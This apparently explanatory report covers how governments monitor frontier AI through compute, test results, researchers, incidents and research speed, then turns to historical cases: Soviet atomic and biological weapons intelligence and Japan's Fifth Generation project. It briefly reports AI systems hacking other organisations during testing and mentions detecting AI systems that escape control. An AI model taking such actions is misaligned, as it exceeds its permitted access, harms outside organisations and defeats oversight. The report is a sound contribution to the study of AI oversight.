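# How governments track and assess frontier AI: indicators, institutions and their record

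## What governments try to find out about AI, and how

Tracking frontier AI means finding out how capable the most advanced AI models are, who is building them and what has gone wrong with them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most information about these models is held within private companies or foreign countries, so officials rely largely on indicators, such as chip purchases or test scores, to infer progress they cannot observe directly.

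Governments at least knew what was happening at home with earlier strategic technologies. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of American military research. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that private companies have instead led AI since deep learning took hold. These companies own almost 94 per cent of the AI computing power in the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's total. As of November 2025, they shared information with the federal government only voluntarily.

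Companies can also stop sharing information. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government could monitor the technology, uses this example to warn against relying on outsiders for information, since their commercial interests then shape what a government learns.

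Systems that a company runs only for its own staff are even harder to examine, because outsiders cannot buy access and test them as they can with products on the market. For these in-house systems, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular legal problem in which a regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has jurisdiction. Failures can also stay hidden. Outsiders learned only through a series of disclosures in summer 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) concludes from this episode that the capacity to check AI is growing more slowly than AI itself.

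### The case for continuous measurement

The best-known proposal for closing the gap, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), predates most of these events. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, noted that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mainly by convening experts. They thought this was too slow and too ad hoc. They wanted governments to measure AI, meaning to gather information that reduces uncertainty about it, and to monitor it, meaning to keep measuring over time so that changes show up. For instance, if AI tools for attacking computers were developing much faster than tools for defending them, a government that tracked both could put money into defence.

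Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both the behaviour of AI systems already in use and the development of new capabilities. For systems in use, they could point to a precedent in facial recognition. An academic audit in 2018 found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. These were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results regularly. Governments could follow new capabilities by counting research papers, watching scores on standard tests, tracking inputs such as computing power, data and funding, and assessing how mature AI had become in fields like medical diagnosis or cyberattack.

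Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the questions themselves and keep control of the core datasets and tools, while contracting out parts of the work to universities or companies. They expected this to produce officials who understood the technology, better-targeted research funding, checks on whether products obeyed the law, comparisons between countries and early warning. They suggested starting with small pilot projects that met a known policy need.

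They also predicted that otherwise companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address, the information gap would widen until surprises led to hurried lawmaking, and private funders would build measurement schemes to suit commercial interests. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 fits the second prediction well. The third looks only partly right. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed existing trackers in 2023, it found one annual report by venture capitalists, but also Stanford University's AI Index, the non-profit research group Epoch and a volunteer-run database of AI incidents. The trackers' main weaknesses were that they might not continue and that they depended on whatever developers chose to publish.

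That dependence exposes a weakness in the original proposal. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments should not seek more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer would get. This limit mattered little while researchers could estimate a model's training compute from the paper about it, but it seriously restricts what governments can learn once companies stop publishing such details and keep some of their systems in-house.

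Parts of the scheme now exist. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models continually. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level ones in 2025. The American counterpart, CAISI, dates from November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since changed its name again. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that legal duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied in the European Union since 2 August 2025.

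### Five families of indicator

**Compute** is the computing power used to train or run AI. Analysts measure it in chips, megawatts of electricity or operations, and they measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments track compute to identify who could build a frontier model, ideally before the model exists, and some reporting rules apply above a set number of FLOP. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged compute much easier to monitor than data or talent, but added that more efficient training or a shift to specialised models could weaken the link between compute and capability.

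**Test results** are meant to show what a model can do. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks so that different models' scores can be compared. A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little computing power, so results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Some testers report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 80 per cent. Egan and colleagues cite similar figures for software tasks: five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. Analysts can also use scores to estimate a capability gap, the number of months by which one model or country trails another, by matching the follower's scores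 to those of earlier models.

Benchmark scores need careful interpretation. A model can do well because the test questions were in its training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell how to reproduce the performance. Even with a sound score, it is hard to judge how dangerous a model is. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for governments to track AI capabilities closely, concedes that threat modelling, which means working out how a capability could lead to harm, is still at an early stage.

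**Researchers** matter because a country needs people who can build frontier models as well as machines to train them on. Governments track where researchers study, work and move to try to learn which countries have this expertise and which are gaining or losing it.

Governments try to track **security incidents** to learn what AI systems do, or help people do, outside the conditions that testers foresaw. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey of 51 experts in which 96 per cent agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. Without such reports, the record is skewed towards spectacular failures, because databases that draw on news stories miss small, pervasive ones. Companies that fear penalties also have reason not to disclose incidents.

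**The speed of research inside companies** is meant to show how far AI is already accelerating the development of better AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined their argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. The relevant evidence is also the hardest to get. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that much of the best information stays inside the companies, so an acceleration could begin with little warning to anyone else.

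Compute and researchers are inputs to AI development, while test scores and incidents are results. Research speed is partly both, since it depends on what current models can do and helps determine how soon the next ones arrive. Inputs tend to show up earlier, although Whittlestone and Clark said only that they "may sometimes" give earlier warning signs than performance does, and that caution seems right. A half-built data centre is visible long before any model comes out of it, but it gives little idea of what the model will be able to do. A test gives a much better idea, but only once there is a model to test. Pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before release, allows earlier testing. Incidents usually provide evidence later still, after harm has occurred.

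Whether a sign is early also depends on what a government wants to know. Egan and colleagues note that once a frontier model shows a capability, it reliably appears soon afterwards in foreign, cheaper or open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Today's test results for a domestic model are therefore an early sign for a government worried about what criminals or rival states will have next year.

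### From collection to decision

Evaluation institutes such as AISI and CAISI are one of three kinds of body that do most of this work. They employ technical staff to test models, and can establish in considerable detail what a model does if its developer gives them access and they can hire people who know how to test it. Their budgets limit that hiring. According to Egan and colleagues, Britain committed about $135 million to its institute in 2024, and the United States committed $10 million or less.

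Horizon-scanning units cover more ground in less depth. They search systematically for early signs of developments that policy has not yet taken into account, mostly using public material such as papers, patents and expert opinion. The British government proposed a horizon-scanning function for AI in March 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that it would take more than a year to start.

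Technology intelligence is the collection and analysis of information on what another country or company can build, or soon will. Intelligence agencies look for what others want to hide and may have secret sources, but secrecy limits how they can use what they learn. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could expose sources or methods, while companies hold information on attacks that the agencies would find useful. Open sources can fill part of the gap. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues for using them to detect AI systems that escape control, for example through records of unexpected network connections, and says analysts must scrutinise a company's safety disclosures as they would any interested party's account of itself.

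The division of responsibilities between these bodies is changing. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US Director of National Intelligence now has a role in a White House task force with six frontier developers, and may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

Information has to go through collection, analysis, warning and decision before it makes a difference. Suppose electricity records suggest that someone has built an unusually large computing cluster. Obtaining those records is collection. Governments can also collect information by asking companies for it, compelling them to provide it, inspecting their systems or protecting employees who come forward. Analysts then estimate how many chips the cluster holds and how large a training run it could support, and state how uncertain those estimates are. They warn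 someone with the power to act that a much stronger model may arrive within a year. That person might decide to strengthen the defences of hospitals and banks, or to negotiate early access to the model.

This process can fail at any stage. Whittlestone and Clark worried most about the later stages, and described a measurement body that does not quite connect to the right parts of government or produce what specific decisions require. Reporting directly to the top of government can also cause problems. Officials at CAISI have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the arrangement has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A warning also does not help a government that cannot respond, so Egan and colleagues pair awareness with the ability to change policy quickly and to contain an incident.

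### Choosing what to measure

A government that tried to follow everything would drown in data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, addresses this in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework for comparing the country's AI competitiveness with that of others. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the outcome that policymakers care about.
2. Identify indicators for it.
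3. Find and analyse the data.
4. Develop policy options and present them with the findings.

In the second step, GAO separates drivers, which cause or enable an outcome, from signals, which describe progress towards it. This is close to the distinction between inputs and results, but one indicator can serve as either. For example, the number of AI researchers is a driver of research and a signal of the state of the workforce.

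GAO gives a hypothetical example in which policymakers want to know how well their country promotes AI exports. Analysts narrow this to the country's influence over global technical standards. They first consider counting memberships in the International Organization for Standardization, but find that only full members can vote, so they look at the level of participation instead. They find no figures on AI research spending, so they use total research spending as a share of national income. This substitute is a proxy indicator, meaning that it measures something related to what the analysts want to know but not identical to it. GAO therefore wants analysts to check proxies wherever possible. Job advertisements, for example, are a poor proxy for demand for workers if companies advertise posts they do not mean to fill.

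Analysts should also test whether the final ranking holds under a different choice of indicators or weights, and should pay more attention to broad trends than to small numerical differences. The framework covers national trends and expressly excludes changes in particular organisations' software or hardware, so it cannot be used to assess what an unreleased model can do. For that harder problem, the framework is mainly useful for its order of work, in which analysts identify the decision to be made before choosing an indicator.

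### Judging the results

Four tests apply to every attempt at tracking. Accuracy is whether the finding was right, judged by what later became known. Lead time is how long before an event the warning came. Coverage is how much of the field the observers could see. A database that draws on published papers may be accurate about every model it lists and still miss all the unreleased ones. Use is whether anyone with authority acted differently because of the finding.

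The tests conflict. Waiting for better evidence improves accuracy but reduces lead time. Use can also make accuracy harder to measure, because a warning that leads a government to prevent the event will later look like a false alarm. For frontier AI, companies often keep the facts secret, so outsiders can't check whether an estimate was right. Older cases are easier to judge because historians know when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb and what became of Japan's computer projects of the 1980s, and can compare the forecasts of the time with what happened.

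## American estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, American intelligence had circulated a report that put the most probable date in mid-1953. The US government has since declassified the estimates and much of the evidence behind them, so historians can follow how capable people arrived at a date almost four years too late.

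The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the new CIA in 1947, was at first responsible for the estimates. Many of its nuclear analysts came from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes how they tried to follow Soviet research through published papers but soon had to give up. Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, the security ministry ran the weapons sites, and by March 1948 CIA field officers reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts relied instead on what they could count from outside, such as ore, industrial materials and the movements of scientists.

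### The estimates and the test

From late 1947 a joint committee of the CIA, the State Department, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the estimate. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, traces its six-monthly reports. With the earlier and later papers that Steury describes, they form this sequence:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
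|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | lower limit only |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | "cannot be estimated", but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 January 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

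Steury observes that more analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate, because the range given in 1946 narrowed to a best guess at its late end. ORE warned that its first attempt was "at best educated guesswork". In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter (1948), then director of the CIA, told President Truman that nobody could determine the project's exact status and that his analysts were projecting forward from American, British and Canadian experience. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, reasoning mainly from the shortage of uranium, forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was closer to the actual date but still too late.

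The last row of the table is correct. ORE issued its Memorandum 225 twenty-two days after the explosion, and seventeen days after an American aircraft had collected debris from it. According to Houghton, 95 per cent of the American experts studying the data were convinced by 14 September that the Soviets had set off a bomb. A note in the National Security Archive (1949) says that the diplomat George Kennan called in colleagues on 19 September to prepare for questions that would follow the president's announcement. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test, attributes the memorandum to the fact that ORE's analysts had little to do with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also have kept the news from them. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) corrected the memorandum on 25 October.

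Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that October that the error was only "a few months". He was measuring from the earliest estimated date, and the committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, later read out the most probable one. Hillenkoetter's defence is weak even by the earliest date, which was about ten months late although it was meant to be cautious. In comments on the July 1949 estimate, Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that military planners used these figures and wanted to be safe, so the estimators assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

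### From ore and calcium to a date

To make a plutonium bomb, engineers refine uranium ore into very pure metal and load it into a reactor, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium. Outsiders who know how much uranium a country has can put an upper limit on its reactor capacity, and if they know when its first reactor started, they can estimate when it will have a bomb.

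Ore looked like the most reliable indicator, because geologists had surveyed the Soviet Union before the war. The deposits they knew of were poor, with ore that often held only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The Americans had nearly all the ore of 50 per cent or more. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves.

Evidence from occupied Germany suggested something much larger. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it east. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts involved, recounts what followed in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal, but for reactor use it must first be distilled to remove traces of boron, which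 would absorb neutrons and stop the nuclear reaction. By mid-January 1947 the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month.

Analysts then checked whether so much calcium could have another use. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. During the war, the Bitterfeld plant in Germany had made about five tons a month for radio valves, at 95 per cent purity, but German industry had no need for distilled calcium on this scale. A source inside the plant supplied papers for three rail cars that left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, a steel town near Moscow. An American laboratory found that samples of the distilled metal were pure enough for reactor work.

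The German scientists who had gone to the Soviet Union, some of them by choice, helped American analysts mainly to learn where the work was being done. A letter home placed Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German wartime project, at Elektrostal. Adolf Krebs, a physicist whom the Soviets took there for a job interview and then let go home, fled to the West and reported that Riehl was making uranium on a production scale. The analysts could not tell from any of this how far the Soviets had got. Steury thinks it should at least have raised their opinion of Soviet expertise, since Germany had been "on the verge" of a bomb, but that seems wrong. According to Houghton, American investigators had discovered in 1944 that the German project was well behind their own, and Lowenhaupt remembered German uranium as full of oxides and voids.

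With the calcium figures, the analysts could estimate the scale of the programme:

1. A Soviet plant distilling 25 tons of calcium a month could support 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.
2. That was roughly enough for two 250-megawatt reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Together they would need about 200 tons for the first loading and 500 tons a year after that.
3. Each ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year from 500 tons. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms.

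American analysts estimated the earliest date for a Soviet bomb by judging when the Soviets had first run a small pilot reactor and adding the time the Americans had taken to get from that stage to a test. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, two years and seven months before the first American test in July 1945. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" in their report. They later assumed that the pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which moved the earliest date to mid-1950. Steury thinks the further move to 1953 probably came from a belief that the Soviets, cut off from foreign ore and equipment, would work slowly.

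### Where the reasoning failed

In June 1947 the analysts wrote that known uranium ore reserves could not supply reactors on the scale that the calcium evidence implied. They trusted their ore figure and concluded that the programme was going badly, though the figure could instead have been too low. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. As late as July 1949 the committee believed that more than four-fifths of Soviet uranium came from outside the country, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Lowenhaupt described these misjudgements as "hubris".

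In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than his analysts had thought, and he raised the forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could build. He did not change the forecast date of the first bomb, which was the estimate that needed correcting. He had also learned that in summer 1947 the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress, which fitted what the analysts already believed.

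Lowenhaupt recalls that the analysts' work on calcium went into the 1948 and 1949 estimates as fast as they produced it, so Burr is too harsh in writing that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) failed to consider the calcium reports. In mid-1949 the analysts calculated that the stockpiled calcium could have made about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore figures indicated a probable 850 tons. They settled on an estimate of one large reactor, although the calcium suggested two.

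The analysts also counted from the wrong starting date. The first Soviet reactor began working in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. In February 1947 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld new and much more realistic purity requirements, because they now had a working reactor to learn from. The analysts knew of the new requirements but attributed them to a smaller experiment. If they had added the American interval between first reactor and first bomb to the true date, they would have arrived at the summer of 1949, within weeks of the actual test. American experience therefore offered a very good timeline for this stage, although Steury holds that it did not offer a valid one. The match may have been partly luck, since the Soviets had worse ore than the Americans but more help.

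Much of that help came from spies, among them Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist whom the British arrested in early 1950. In July 1950 the CIA still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the project. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the first test would have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951. That is after the earliest date in the estimates, so espionage can explain why that date was wrong. But it is still about two years or more before the probable date of mid-1953, so espionage cannot explain most of the error in that date.

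Some of the best evidence was misleading. A reactor of this kind needs a material to slow neutrons, and the main choices were graphite and heavy water. By July 1949 the committee had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but, as Arneson put it, "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. Reactors using only heavy water could not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the plutonium for the first bomb came from a graphite reactor, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes. In hindsight, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had inferred the use of graphite from the calcium, which the Soviets wanted purer than a heavy-water reactor required.

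The analysts also underestimated how hard the Soviet leadership would push the programme. They had expected export controls to slow it, and in March 1948 judged that its plants were short of laboratory equipment. In its October 1949 correction, the CIA attributed the early success to the programme's "top priority". Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell whether the controls had slowed the programme, but was sure they had pushed Soviet industry to make more kinds of equipment itself.

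Several scientists made more accurate forecasts with less information. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck wrote in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. That September, 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, warned against using the American experience as a guide, because Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work. Many such scientists knew Soviet physicists from the European laboratories of the 1920s and 1930s. Houghton argues that officials discounted them because they also campaigned for international control of atomic energy. However, their forecasts rested on general reasoning rather than information about the Soviet project, and not all were exact. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb in three years, which was too early.

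Historians disagree about who failed. Steury blames the analysts, who had timely and detailed reports from Bitterfeld, and points out that none of ORE's roughly 80 estimates dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained in September 1949 of figures "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning". Houghton thinks that collection and the sharing of information failed just as badly. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld information the CIA had asked for, and the CIA's own collectors kept material from its analysts on security grounds. Steury has the better case on uranium, since the analysts already had the contrary evidence. Houghton's case is stronger for events inside the Soviet Union, because Lowenhaupt could recall only one additional informant on Elektrostal before mid-1950.

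Houghton argues that officials who thought a Soviet bomb was years away felt no urgency about repairing atomic intelligence, so the poor estimates helped keep later ones poor. The Bitterfeld reports led the American command in Germany to stop shipments of vacuum pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone. They also led British and American officers to prepare in 1948 to sabotage the calcium with boron. Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped for a year, and the Soviets tested their bomb before the plan could go ahead.

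### How air filters caught the test

The Americans had meanwhile prepared to detect a Soviet test. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the air force responsible for a detection system. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and other officials wanted one to avoid what they called an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network was operating routinely by spring 1949, months before the first Soviet test.

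An atomic explosion in the open air produces radioactive fragments of split atoms, called fission products, which the wind carries across borders. Weather aircraft flew with filters to catch them. On 3 September a WB-29 made a routine flight from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactivity on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert. Burr notes that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

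Hillenkoetter reported the contamination to Truman on 9 September. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). The *Report of Surveilance* also listed volcanic activity, gases from Hanford, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant as possibilities.

Further samples settled the question within two weeks. British crews flew special sorties after the Americans warned that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the air samples, and Los Alamos confirmed its findings. The scientists concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, and meteorologists traced the samples to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. Truman announced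 the explosion on 23 September.

Detecting a Soviet test was easier than forecasting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The detectors only had to establish whether an explosion had happened. Its debris left the Soviet Union, so they could collect it without entering the country, and separate laboratories could check one another's results. The forecasters had to infer the state of a hidden programme from a few of its supplies, using assumptions they mostly could not test. The detectors were also lucky. Lowenhaupt says the air force intercepted the debris "almost by happenstance", and a fuller network with seismic and acoustic detection was not yet in place.

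Detecting the Soviet test gave the United States no advance warning, and Houghton counts it as a minor success among larger failures. But it allowed Truman to announce the bomb before the Soviets could boast of it. The news also helped prompt NSC 68, the government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. Forecasting did not immediately improve. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, although Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. This estimate erred in the opposite direction by overestimating a rival, as Western observers did again in the 1980s with Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

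### A weapons programme with fewer physical signs

Western governments had no equivalent of the air filters to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that passed for a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Its institutes used fermenters, drying equipment and secure laboratories, which a real vaccine maker might also need. Analysts had no evidence comparable to the purchase of 30 tons of distilled calcium, which made sense only for a bomb, and Biopreparat could develop its weapons without a test that spread debris around the northern hemisphere.

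The most conspicuous sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory at a separate military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected weapons work. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Confirming the cause in 1979 would have exposed only one site and given little indication of how many others there were.

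Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network of institutes developing plague and other diseases as weapons. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. Biopreparat's first deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and described a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Such accounts were harder to check than a sample of calcium. Russia agreed in 1992 to further visits to civilian sites, but it has never opened its main military biological laboratories to Western inspectors.

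## Western assessments of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

At an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented a plan to build computers that could reason. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would run the Fifth Generation project for ten years, in three phases, at a cost of about $500 million. Unlike the secret Soviet atomic programme, the project had published plans, so foreign governments only had to judge their merit.

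A conventional program lists the steps a computer should carry out. In logic programming, which the Japanese chose, the programmer instead supplies facts and rules, such as "Aiko is Ken's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and the computer works out what follows. Each step in this reasoning is an inference. A hard question can involve a vast number of possible chains of inference, so the Japanese planned machines in which many processors would work on different chains at once.

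A new institute, ICOT, began the work in 1982 with staff from Japan's computer manufacturers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts around 100 young engineers. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist looking back at a 1982 report, writes that the project aimed to produce complete hardware and software systems for the main computer applications of the 1990s, and to raise Japan's prestige by answering the charge that the country only exploited other people's research.

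### How the plan became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University did more than anyone to alarm Americans about the project. He was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The Japanese planners had consulted him, and in his keynote speech in Tokyo he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that, back home, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger.

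In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than raw materials, so Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate computing. They believed success would make Japan the world's leading industrial power, and they wanted the United States to respond with a large project of its own.

The weakest part of the argument was its assumption that the machines would work. Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI scientist who reviewed the book that year, pointed out that leading American researchers had claimed in 1958 to be close to building similar machines.

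Congress was more receptive. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and its success with cars was fresh in people's minds. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a hearing in April 1983 at which Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, complained that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". DARPA had asked for $50 million to start a computing programme, and Battista recommended that it spend substantially more.

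### What governments funded

| Programme | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 to 1992, with a two-year follow-up | ¥54.15 billion spent |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 to 1993 | about $600 million planned for the first five years, about $1 billion spent in all |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 to 1990 | £350 million, of which about £200 million from government |
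| ESPRIT (European Community) | main programme from 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years |

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the American programme, promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It tied the research to three military uses: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. Congress approved the programme that December. Meanwhile, American companies had set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which spent about $300 million over eight years.

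Britain announced the Alvey research programme on 28 April 1983. It covered software engineering, chip design, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers. Companies had to pay half the cost of their own research, and the government's share came out of existing budgets. The minister Lord Trefgarne called Alvey a necessary response to the Japanese initiative (Hansard, 1983). When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee report that had proposed Alvey, though he was sure the sum was "fairly substantial".

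Garvey describes an arms race in which the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT, but the dates don't fit this account well. More than seven months before Congress approved the American money, Trefgarne told the Lords that British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT.

### Sending scientists to look

Governments also paid experts to visit Japan. The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), at Loyola College in Maryland, recruited panels of American specialists and sent each panel to study one technology. The panels judged whether Japan was ahead of, level with or behind the United States, and whether it was gaining ground. The centre later extended the method to other countries as the World Technology Evaluation Center (WTEC).

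One seven-member panel, funded by the National Science Foundation and DARPA, studied expert systems and related technology. Its members visited 19 sites in March 1992, sent a draft to their hosts for review and published the final report in May 1993 (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*, 1994). Feigenbaum, who chaired the panel, said in a summary reported by the Stanford University News Service that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and made them part of their industrial operations. "Companies just do it without endless analysis and discussion," he said. One of these companies, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year.

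This finding concerned how well companies used a fairly established technology, which was not what had caused the alarm of 1983. It also came from a man assessing his own speciality in a country he had once presented as a threat. Review by the hosts would have caught factual mistakes, but it also gave them a chance to object to criticism. The panel arrived in the project's tenth year, too late to inform the decisions of 1983.

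Foreigners could inspect the project earlier because ICOT was unusually open. Alvey's managers led a British visit there, and Hansard (1985) records a return visit by ICOT's management that October. The National Science Foundation paid for American researchers to work inside the institute. The first, Tick, spent a year there from September 1987. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) compares the institute's research environment with that of IBM's laboratory at Yorktown Heights.

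American officials made poor use of such access. For *Foreign Technology* (1992), GAO asked the people who had drawn up the government's lists of critical technologies how they learned about foreign work. They relied on briefings, their own agencies' experts, intelligence and conversations with one another. Several said that the official clearinghouses for foreign research were out of date or too general. A Defense Intelligence Agency database covered only flat-panel displays, and secrecy rules barred most potential users from seeing it. Several officials and company representatives thought visits by researchers were among the best sources, yet in 1989 Japanese researchers on long stays in American laboratories outnumbered Americans in Japan by more than two to one.

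### What the project had achieved by 1992

On 3 June 1992 ICOT brought foreign scientists to a Tokyo hotel to evaluate its work. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the expected participants as researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Shapiro, who spoke there, compared the event to "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials in the room, meant to persuade them to keep the institute open. Praise from this group was likely, so its criticism carries more weight.

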